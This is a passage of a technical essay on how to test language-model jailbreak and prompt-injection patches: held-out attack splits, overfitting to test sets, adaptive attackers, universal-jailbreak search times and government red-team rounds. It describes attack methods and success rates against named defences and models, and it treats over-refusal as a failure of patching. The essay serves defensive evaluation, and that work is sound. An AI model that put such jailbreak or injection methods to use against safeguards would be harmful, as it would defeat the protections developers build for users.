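A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it reliably distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the campaign instead broke the safe model 85% of the time, a failure would lower those odds by only a third. Estimating the 90% requires a positive control, a model known to be vulnerable. A patching team can use its unpatched model, giving it to some of the red-teamers without telling them which version they have. If they also fail to break the unpatched model, the failure to break the patched one is weak evidence that it is safe.

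## Keeping attacks out of the patching process

The calculations so far assume that the test attacks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter, which is no longer true once a team has built a patch from them. A classifier trained on 200 successful prompts may learn to recognise harmful requests, or it may learn only the phrases and formats those prompts share. It blocks all 200 in both cases, so the team can tell which it learned only by testing it on attacks that weren't used to build the patch.

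Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Overfitting can also cause over-refusal. If most known attacks are long role-play stories, the model may learn to refuse all such stories, including harmless ones from novelists, without getting better at resisting short, direct attacks.

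### Why a random split fails

Building the patch on a random half of the attacks and testing it on the other half does not show whether it stops new kinds of attack if the two halves share templates. The earlier set of 200 prompts, for example, was made from 20 templates with ten variants each. After a random split, there is a 98% chance that every template in the test half also appears in the building half. A patch that recognises only those 20 templates would then reduce the attack success rate on the test half to zero.

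If the team instead puts ten whole templates on each side, a patch that recognises only the templates it was built on leaves the rate on the other ten unchanged, so the team can now see from the test that the patch is narrow.

### Levels of separation

Teams can separate the test attacks from the patch to different degrees. The tests below run roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

| Held-out attacks | What a low success rate supports |
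|---|---|
| New wordings of known attacks | The patch doesn't depend on exact wording |
| New attacks from the same source | The patch works on the attacks this red team or program tends to produce |
| An unseen attack family | The patch works against at least one method it wasn't built for |
| An unseen task domain | The protection carries over to at least one other kind of work |
| An independent red team | Attackers with their own ideas rarely succeed with the time and access they had |

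The order is only approximate, because an unseen attack family may happen to be weak. Running the held-out attacks on the unpatched model as well would show whether it is.

Some patches do generalise. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on one family of harmful prompts at a time. When trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. The average was 98.3% after training on human-written jailbreak templates alone, 97.2% on GCG attacks alone, and 96.6% on all three families together. Over-refusal stayed between 10% and 11.5% throughout.

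This defence probably responds more to the harmful request than to how the attack presents it. The averages could still hide one attack family that the defence handles poorly. The training families were also all well known, so the result is weaker evidence about unpublished methods.

An easy way to get past the "same source" level is to test on data that other people collected. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training data from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, by generating several jailbreaks for each request. It kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. It then measured attack success on two other datasets, one containing jailbreak attempts annotated by people. The filtered examples would have made a poor test even without training, because they were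 selected for successful attacks and their success rate would regress to the mean.

### Splitting by family

To split attacks by family, the team has to record where each attack came from before it builds any patches. Useful labels are the method, the harm requested, the person or program that wrote the attack, and any earlier attack it was adapted from. The team then assigns whole families to patch building, to repeated testing during development, or to the sealed set, which it uses once at the end.

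Near-duplicate attacks can connect groups that look separate. Language models can turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used the average similarity of embeddings to measure how varied its attacks were. A patching team can use embedding similarity to find near-duplicates on opposite sides of the split and move both to one side. The team also needs the written labels, since a translated or encoded copy of an attack may have a quite different embedding.

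Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an attacker, but their design also suits testing patches. They took adversarial goals from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, and held some out of training. A language model judged the attacks during training, while garak's detectors judged the attacks on the held-out goals. Changing the judge matters because a model trained against one judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. For example, a patched model might learn to open with a phrase that the judge classifies as a refusal and then answer the question.

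With only a few families, the result depends heavily on which one the team holds out. The team can hold out each family in turn, building a separate patch each time, and report all the results. This is practical for a small classifier but probably not for a full round of model training.

### Who sees the held-out attacks

Holding out prompts does little good if the developers can read them. Someone outside the patching group should keep them, run the tests and return only the agreed result. The tests also need to stay out of ordinary usage logs, which may later become training data. Access to transcripts needs tighter control than access to scores, since a developer who reads 20 failures will find it very hard not to fix those 20.

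The evaluation group ARC Evals, now METR, recommends a similar division for measuring what AI agents can do. It advises evaluators to improve the agent on one set of tasks and score it on another, and to treat a much higher score on the first set as a possible sign of overfitting. If they see that sign, it advises them to also test a version less closely fitted to the first set, to check whether the fitting has made performance worse. A patching team could use a version from an earlier round for this test. ARC Evals called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

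Held-out sets also need replacing. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after use. In patching, attacks from a used set can join the development tests, and later the training data, while a fresh set replaces them. Since good attacks take a lot of work to produce, a team should decide at the start how many sets it can build.

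### How held-out attacks wear out

A team can overfit to a held-out set without training on it. Suppose the team tests a patch, sees a rate of 12%, changes the patch and tests again on the same attacks. The second patch depends on the first score, and the first score depends partly on which attacks happened to be in the set. After enough rounds, the patches work better against those attacks than against attacks in general.

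If the team fixes all its versions before testing any of them, reusing the same attacks adds little error. For k versions and n independent attacks, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound, which is that the chance of any measured rate being off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 attacks and 95% confidence, the largest error is at most 4.3 points for one version and 6.4 points for 100. This limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k.

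This bound fails when each version depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the problem with an attack on the scoring system. For example, a developer could submit filters that block or allow each prompt at random, to be scored on a held-out set of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. About half the filters score above 50% by luck. The developer keeps those and combines them by majority vote. The combined filter does well on the held-out set but is no better than a coin toss on new prompts. Its advantage on the held-out set grows in proportion to √(k/n).

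The last column below is a rough calculation of that advantage, using normal approximations:

| Versions tested on 1,000 prompts | Largest error if fixed in advance, 95% confidence | Average overstatement from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 21 points |

The two error columns measure different things, so the relevant comparison is how fast each grows. No honest team would submit random filters, but an automated search that proposes hundreds of patches and combines the best ones might come close to doing so.

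### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to ask a held-out set many questions without wearing it out. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the held-out set. It uses a second set that the developers can see freely. For a patch, it would work like this:

1. The developers submit a version and ask for its attack success rate.
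2. The algorithm computes the rate on the visible set and on the held-out set.
3. It compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the rate on the visible set. The developers learn only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out rate with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
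6. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it limits how much the answers can depend on any one held-out attack.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Measured in the usual way, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate near 50%. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst using Thresholdout still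 found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee is much less practical than the experiment. If a team wants answers to 100 questions within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the constants in the proof require about 55 million held-out attacks, whereas testing 100 versions fixed in advance would require about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues used far looser settings in the experiment than the proof requires, and they say the proof's values aren't meant for direct use.

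If the patch trained on the visible set, the rate on that set will usually be close to zero, so nearly every question would reveal a gap and use up the budget. The guarantee doesn't require the visible set to be a training set, so a team can instead use development attacks that the patch never trained on. The team can also deduct from the budget only when the visible set makes the patch look too good.

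Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and suits release decisions particularly well. If a team stops at its first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so each version is the one the developers would have built after that many failures, whatever attacks were in the set. The ordinary bound for versions fixed in advance still applies. If a team tests ten versions against the same 104 hidden attacks and releases only one that withstands them all, the chance of ever passing a version with a true rate of 5% or more is at most 5%, the same as with 104 fresh attacks each time. This works only if the attacks are independent and the developers see no scores, prompts or transcripts. Even then, the team needs a sealed set to estimate the released model's rate.

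### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder compares each new score with the entrant's best so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

The entrant therefore never sees small lucky gains. The proof relies on the Ladder revealing little. With a margin of 5 points, a score can improve at most about 20 times, which limits the number of different histories an entrant could see. For k submissions and n test items, the error on the best score grows roughly as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even thousands of submissions add limited error. In the worst case, keeping the error within 10 points over 100 submissions, with 95% confidence, still takes about 40,000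 test items by the paper's formula.

Another version of the Ladder sets its margin automatically, using a paired comparison of the new submission and the best one so far. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against it with 4,000 hidden labels and found only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard was badly wrong. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the two leaderboards produced nearly the same ranking.

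A patching team could use the Ladder during development, with the attack success rate as the score, but the developers couldn't tell a patch that changed nothing from one that made the model worse. They would also need to share one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so five groups that each get their own scores need about five times as many attacks.

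### What re-tests of ImageNet and Kaggle found

These worst cases should be visible in the history of machine learning, where researchers have reused the same test sets for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked two of the most heavily used, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which test whether a model can identify what is in a picture. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested models from about a decade of research on them.

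Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, probably because the new pictures were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues divide the fall into overfitting from adaptation to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the old and new sets, and sampling error, which was only about one point. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them on the longest history of scores. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they could almost reproduce the original ImageNet scores.

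A patching team faces the same ambiguity whenever it replaces a set of attacks. If the failure rate goes from 5% on the old set to 12% on the new one, the patch may have overfitted, or the new attacks may be stronger. Running several older versions of the model on both sets helps distinguish the two explanations.

Kaggle, a competition platform, provides a cleaner test. It randomly divides each test set into a public part, used for the scores entrants see, and a private part, hidden until the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared scores on the two parts across 120 competitions and found little overfitting, typically under one percentage point of accuracy even among top submissions.

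The exceptions are more like red-team sets than the typical competition is. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000, but they came from brain recordings of seven people, much as 200 attacks may come from 20 templates. In a third, the public and private test sets were not random samples from the same source.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the forbidden practice of choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, by looking at test scores. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. Choosing from 30 settings this way inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points on average, usually less than the variation between repeated runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no overtuning in about 60% of the tuning runs it analysed.

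When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the rankings barely changed. When they tuned only one of the models, it overtook another model in 18 of 40 cases. Comparing a patched model with an unpatched one is unfair in a similar way, because the team has adjusted only the patched model in response to the attacks.

### Why patches may overfit more

The reassuring studies mostly concern people who use a test set's scores, whereas patch building often uses the attacks themselves. Fregonara and colleagues also measured this difference, as a check on their experiment. On a small digit-recognition task where accuracy started at 54–65%, choosing settings by test score raised it by about one point, while training directly on the test examples raised it to 100%.

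If someone adds the transcript of a successful held-out attack to the next round's training data, the team is training on the test. Theories about repeatedly querying a held-out set no longer apply, and the success rate on that attack is almost no guide to the rates on others. The ImageNet and Kaggle results support reusing a held-out set for a few rounds of scoring, but not reusing attacks that have entered the training data.

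Patching also lacks some protection that the older benchmarks had. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test set is harder to overfit when there are many possible answers, as with ImageNet's hundreds of categories. An attack has only two possible outcomes, success or failure. Red-team sets also tend to be smaller, with hundreds of attacks compared with ImageNet's 50,000 pictures. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which ignores earlier results when it proposes the next setting. They warn that methods that learn from earlier results, including tuning by hand, could overfit more. A developer who studies each failure before writing the next patch is using such a method. Attackers also adapt to each patch, while the pictures in a benchmark stay the same.

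### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 used several levels of separation at once. It mainly concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it disobey its developer or user. Wallace and colleagues trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models, and used its attacks in GPT-5.6's training. They then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

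| Test | Kept out of GPT-5.6's training | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks | The half of the attacks that had succeeded most often | GPT-Red |
| Held-out datasets | One dataset from each domain, such as web search | GPT-Red |
| Agentic coding | The entire domain | GPT-Red |
| Automated exercise | Scenarios modelled on a 2025 public competition | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 directly |
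| Recorded human attacks | Attacks from the competition itself | People |

On the first three tests, which used held-out sets of attacks, the share GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% on one test to 89% on another. Some scores could not reach 100% whatever the model did, because the labels and grading were noisy. In the automated exercise, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, and the older the model, the more attacks succeeded. None of the recorded human attacks worked. One was graded as a success, but a person checked it and found a grading error.

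The attack success rate of nearly 50% on the stronger-attacks test is consistent with the rate of under 4% in the exercise. The test contains only attacks already known to work well against some model, while the exercise's rate covers everything GPT-Red tried. Neither rate estimates how often GPT-5.6 would fail in ordinary use.

Training on weaker attacks and testing on stronger ones is a sensible and demanding version of the "same source" test. But Wallace and colleagues measured each attack's strength over a limited, unspecified number of trials, so luck partly determined which half each attack landed in. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on average, their true success rates follow a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each attack gets five trials. The stronger half would then have a measured success rate of 74% but a true rate of 62%, while the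 weaker half would measure 26% with a true rate of 38%.

Anyone who used 74% as the baseline would therefore credit a useless patch with a 12-point improvement that was only regression to the mean. With 20 trials per attack, the error would shrink to about 4 points. OpenAI's reported figures avoid this error because they give GPT-5.6's own results instead of the drop from the sorting score. The sorting is still imperfect, since some truly strong attacks end up in the training half. The scores also depend on the target model. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks tailored to one model often failed on another, so GPT-5.6 may have resisted some of the "strong" attacks only because GPT-Red had designed them for a different model.

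GPT-Red also generates the attacks in every test but the last. Holding out the coding domain gives good evidence that GPT-5.6's resistance carries over to new tasks, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to new attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks in the other domains. The same limit applies to most of the six separate benchmarks in which the attacker writes directly to the model, since five of them came from OpenAI's own automated attackers. The sixth came from an online game called Tensor Trust. Resistance rose most strikingly, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, on a type of attack that GPT-Red also produces.

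GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers when both attacked GPT-5.1 in the competition's scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack it never tries. The recorded human attacks are the only ones in the table from an independent source, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adjust them when they failed against it.

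## Testing a patch with attackers who respond to it

Suppose a team could draw its held-out attacks at random from all of last month's jailbreak attempts. The measured success rate would be an unbiased estimate of how often those attempts succeed against the patched model. But the attackers were working against the old model, and the patch gives them a reason to try something else.

Suppose attackers use ten kinds of attack equally often. A patch stops nine of them completely, but the tenth still works half the time, so the held-out attacks succeed 5% of the time. Once attackers notice that nine kinds always fail, they switch to the tenth, and half their attempts succeed. The 5% figure was correct for the original mix of attacks, but attackers no longer use that mix. They can make this switch without inventing anything new, and attackers who study how the patched model responds can often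 do better still.

An adaptive attacker is someone who changes their attacks in response to the defence. A team can test a patch against adaptive attackers by giving them the patched model and time to work on it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

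Three of the four attack methods were automated loops that proposed prompts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to propose better ones. One loop used the model's gradients, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one had a language model rewrite the most promising prompts. The fourth method was an online competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand.

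| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% success on each |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | success in every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% on each |
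| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of scenarios, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

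### Overfitting or weak tests?

The gap between 1% and 95% may exist because the defences overfitted to known attacks, or because the original tests used attacks too weak to reveal much about any defence. Nasr and colleagues blame both and don't estimate how much each contributed, but their results make it possible to partly separate the two.

Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither trains on attacks, so neither can overfit to them. The rise in their attack success rates from about 1% to above 95% must therefore come almost entirely from the difference between the benchmark's fixed attacks and the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign did train on attacks, and its rate rose by nearly the same amount, from 2% to 96%. Weak tests are therefore enough to produce the whole gap, and overfitting may have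 added little that we could detect from these numbers.

Overfitting is more plausible for the filters and RPO, because the filters were trained on known jailbreaks or injections and RPO's developers tuned its instruction against attacks they had generated. Measuring it would require testing each defence on new attacks about as strong as the known ones, written by people who had never seen the defence. If those attacks succeeded, the defence had probably overfitted. If they failed but adaptive attacks succeeded, adaptation would explain the difference.

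Part of the gap also comes from the number of attempts, because an adaptive search tries many prompts before it reports a success, while the fixed attacks don't change when they fail. Only MELON isolates the effect of knowing the defence, which raised the success rate by 19 points.

A developer might fairly object that almost any defence will fail against attackers with unlimited time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also say that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. A patch that increases the time an attack takes from ten minutes to a month may be well worth having, even if an adaptive test with no limits would show a 100% attack success rate both before and after the patch.

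### Measuring the attacker's effort

An average over a fixed set of attacks can't show this difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement for anyone facing that mix of attacks. But a determined attacker needs only one method that works, and the 8.5% doesn't measure how long it takes to find one or whether it would work on every request.

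Testers therefore often look for a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works on most harmful requests in some area, and record how long the search takes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known attack to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but breaking the other's took over seven hours and a new attack. The UK government describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

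The direction of the difference is probably right, but one search per system gives a very imprecise estimate of its size. As a rough model, suppose an expert has a constant chance per hour of finding a jailbreak. If both systems were equally hard to break, the chance that one search would take at least 42 times as long as the other, in the observed direction, is 1 / (1 + 42), or 2.3%. Under the same model, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. With five independent attackers on each system, the interval would extend only a factor of 3.7 on either side of the measured ratio.

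The constant-chance model is crude because the ten-minute search mostly involved looking up a known attack. The measure also has a deeper problem, since a jailbreak that takes the first attacker seven hours to find takes everyone else minutes to use once the method is public. The time to find a jailbreak and the time to use one therefore need separate figures.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) calls the time it takes to find a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". The time also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A company that reported only the five hours would be describing its best-defended area. Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted investment in safeguards, because a model's general ability explained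 only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks in data from a public attack competition.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to that report.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. They tested these on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, dropping weak combinations early to save money. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

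| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's, so a skilled attacker would probably pay much less than $58.

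The zeros are good news about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but many combinations could still work. By the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the share that work is 0.3%. The techniques can form over 100 million combinations, so that limit allows for roughly 300,000 working ones.

The judge may also have missed some successes. When people checked its verdicts, it had missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If those errors were random, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably cluster on partial answers, since hundreds of combinations reached the threshold on Grok 4.5. Even so, the high threshold and the judge's missed jailbreaks both lower the count.

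Timm and colleagues left out all adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses, because running such searches across all the requests would have cost too much. Other testers did use them. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. FAR.AI's tests had found no universal jailbreaks for that model. UK AISI also found a single-exchange jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 within hours and adapted it to longer agent tasks within days.

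These tests differ in their requests, criteria and dates, and the developers may have changed the safeguards between tests. Even so, it seems clear that safeguards can resist 1,500 prepared attacks and still fall to a good adaptive attacker in less than a day.

Old attacks are still worth testing because some models fail even those. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every harmful request made directly. But a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged 100% of the time and took about 15 minutes to apply. Replaying known attacks before release would have caught this. After an open-weight model is released, the developer can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

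OpenAI used both approaches for GPT-6 Astra, re-running jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

### Patching with government red teams

Some developers now run the whole cycle with outside attackers who return after each patch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such arrangement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and UK AISI repeatedly attacked Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard Claude models against jailbreaks. The two organizations tested several early versions and kept finding weaknesses before and after release.

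The testers had far more access than ordinary users. Anthropic gave them models with full, partial and no protection, documents about how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores for their attempts. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each layer of defence. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

One universal jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so that the classifiers didn't detect them. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. It could instead have trained the classifiers to recognise that disguise, and the patched version would have passed a re-test on the same attack. Anthropic doesn't report attack success rates or search times from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the new design was to beat.

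In another case, the testers' automated system started with a fairly ineffective jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. The original jailbreak would have looked like a minor problem in a fixed test. But an adaptive attacker can build on an attack that works only occasionally, so a patching team should consider how even the weakest attacks that still work could be improved.

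OpenAI ran a similar cycle before releasing GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Whenever someone reported a jailbreak, it reproduced the attack, built a fix and tested again. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

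UK AISI found jailbreaks in every round of testing, so OpenAI could never have released the model under a rule to keep patching until the red team finds nothing. OpenAI instead argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the chain. That may be reasonable, but the argument concerns the whole system, and fixing individual jailbreaks adds little support for it if the next one also takes hours to find. Comparing search times across successive rounds with equal budgets would show whether the fixes were making jailbreaks harder to find.

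### Old attacks on new models

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) helps show how misleading replayed attacks can be. Mitra ran the same adaptive search separately against four generations of Google's open Gemma models, then replayed the attacks from each generation on the others. The search evolves a varied collection of attacks by rewriting and recombining the ones that score best.

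| Model | Attacks evolved against this model | Attacks replayed from other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | not listed separately |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

A new search for attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time. A team that instead replayed its Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to at most 6.7%, and might have announced that the new model was about three times as safe. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because the Gemma 2 search had kept the highest-scoring attack of each kind, but much of it probably occurred because the attacks suited Gemma 2 and not Gemma 3.

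Mitra ran each search only three times per model. Every Gemma 3 run had a higher success rate than every Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 run, but with so few runs, even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10. The models also differ in size and design, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Harmful prompts with no evolved attack succeeded more often on Gemma 3 (11.3%) than on Gemma 2 (5.2%), which makes a real decline in robustness more likely.

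The results also depended heavily on the definition of success. An earlier version of the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success and reported success rates of 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9% for Gemma 2, 3 and 4. The November 2026 revision counts only answers that the judge also labels harmful. The order of the models stays the same, but the old measure overstated the success of replayed attacks by a factor of 6 to 16. The new labels are still uncertain, since a larger judge model confirmed only 74% of the harmful verdicts in a small check.

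*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found a newer model more vulnerable to attack than an older one. Two attack methods, an adaptive search and a set of persuasion techniques, succeeded 2.7% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. The adaptive search was the strongest method against every model in the study, and fixed templates were the weakest.

Averages can also hide a shift from one kind of harm to another. FAR.AI's expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, so a report on biology alone would have wrongly suggested a complete fix.

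### When the red team runs out of ideas

A falling number of findings may mean that the model has improved, or that the red team has already found most of what it can find. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, and a team has the skills to find 30 of them. In each round, the team finds half of those it can find that are still open, and the developers fix them. The team finds 15 weaknesses in the first round, then about 8, 4, 2 and 1. After the fifth round the model looks nearly fixed, but about 70 weaknesses remain. A new team able to find a different, randomly chosen 30 of the original 100 would find about 11 in its first round.

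Automated attackers can similarly narrow the range of attacks they try. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other for 12 rounds, in three runs. The attacker earned a reward only for successful attacks. To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, then averaged the distances between the embeddings of attacks on the same request.

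By round 12, diversity had fallen by 37% to 39%. The attacker's first attempt against the original defender succeeded on 58% to 85% of the requests, up from 4% or less before training. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training.

So no one could tell from the number of successes that the attacks were becoming more alike. Training a defender on these attacks gives it many examples of a few weaknesses. If it learns to resist those attacks, the success rate could drop sharply while other weaknesses remain, although Tava didn't test this with a second attacker.

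The size of the narrowing is uncertain, even though the three figures are similar. The trained attacker wrote longer prompts, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured fall in diversity to between 28% and 32%. Tava also stopped training after seeing that diversity was below the chosen threshold in all three runs, when earlier checks at rounds 4 and 8 had not met the full criterion. Stopping then probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. The attacker was a single model trained in one way, so the percentages are weak evidence about human red teams.

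Attackers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the attacker was a language model that sometimes refused to write the attack. These refusals removed three of the ten possible attack turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. Teams should therefore report how many attacks reached the target model.

### Budgets, new attackers and the old version

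To compare two versions fairly, a team can fix the attackers' budget of working hours, attempts and computing costs before testing starts. It should also fix what the attackers know about the defence and what feedback they get. MELON's results show that knowledge of the defence alone can make a large difference.

With a fixed budget, some attackers will run out of time, and the analysis has to include them. Suppose five attackers break the old version after 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 hours. On the patched version, with a limit of 20 hours, two succeed after 8 and 12 hours and three fail. Averaging only the successful searches gives 3 hours before the patch and 10 after it. Dividing the total hours, including the 60 spent on failed searches, by the number of successes gives 15 / 5 = 3 hours before and 80 / 2 = 40 hours after. By this estimate, the patch made a jailbreak take about 13 times as long to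 find. The estimate again assumes a constant chance of success per hour, and it is very imprecise because only two attackers broke the patched version.

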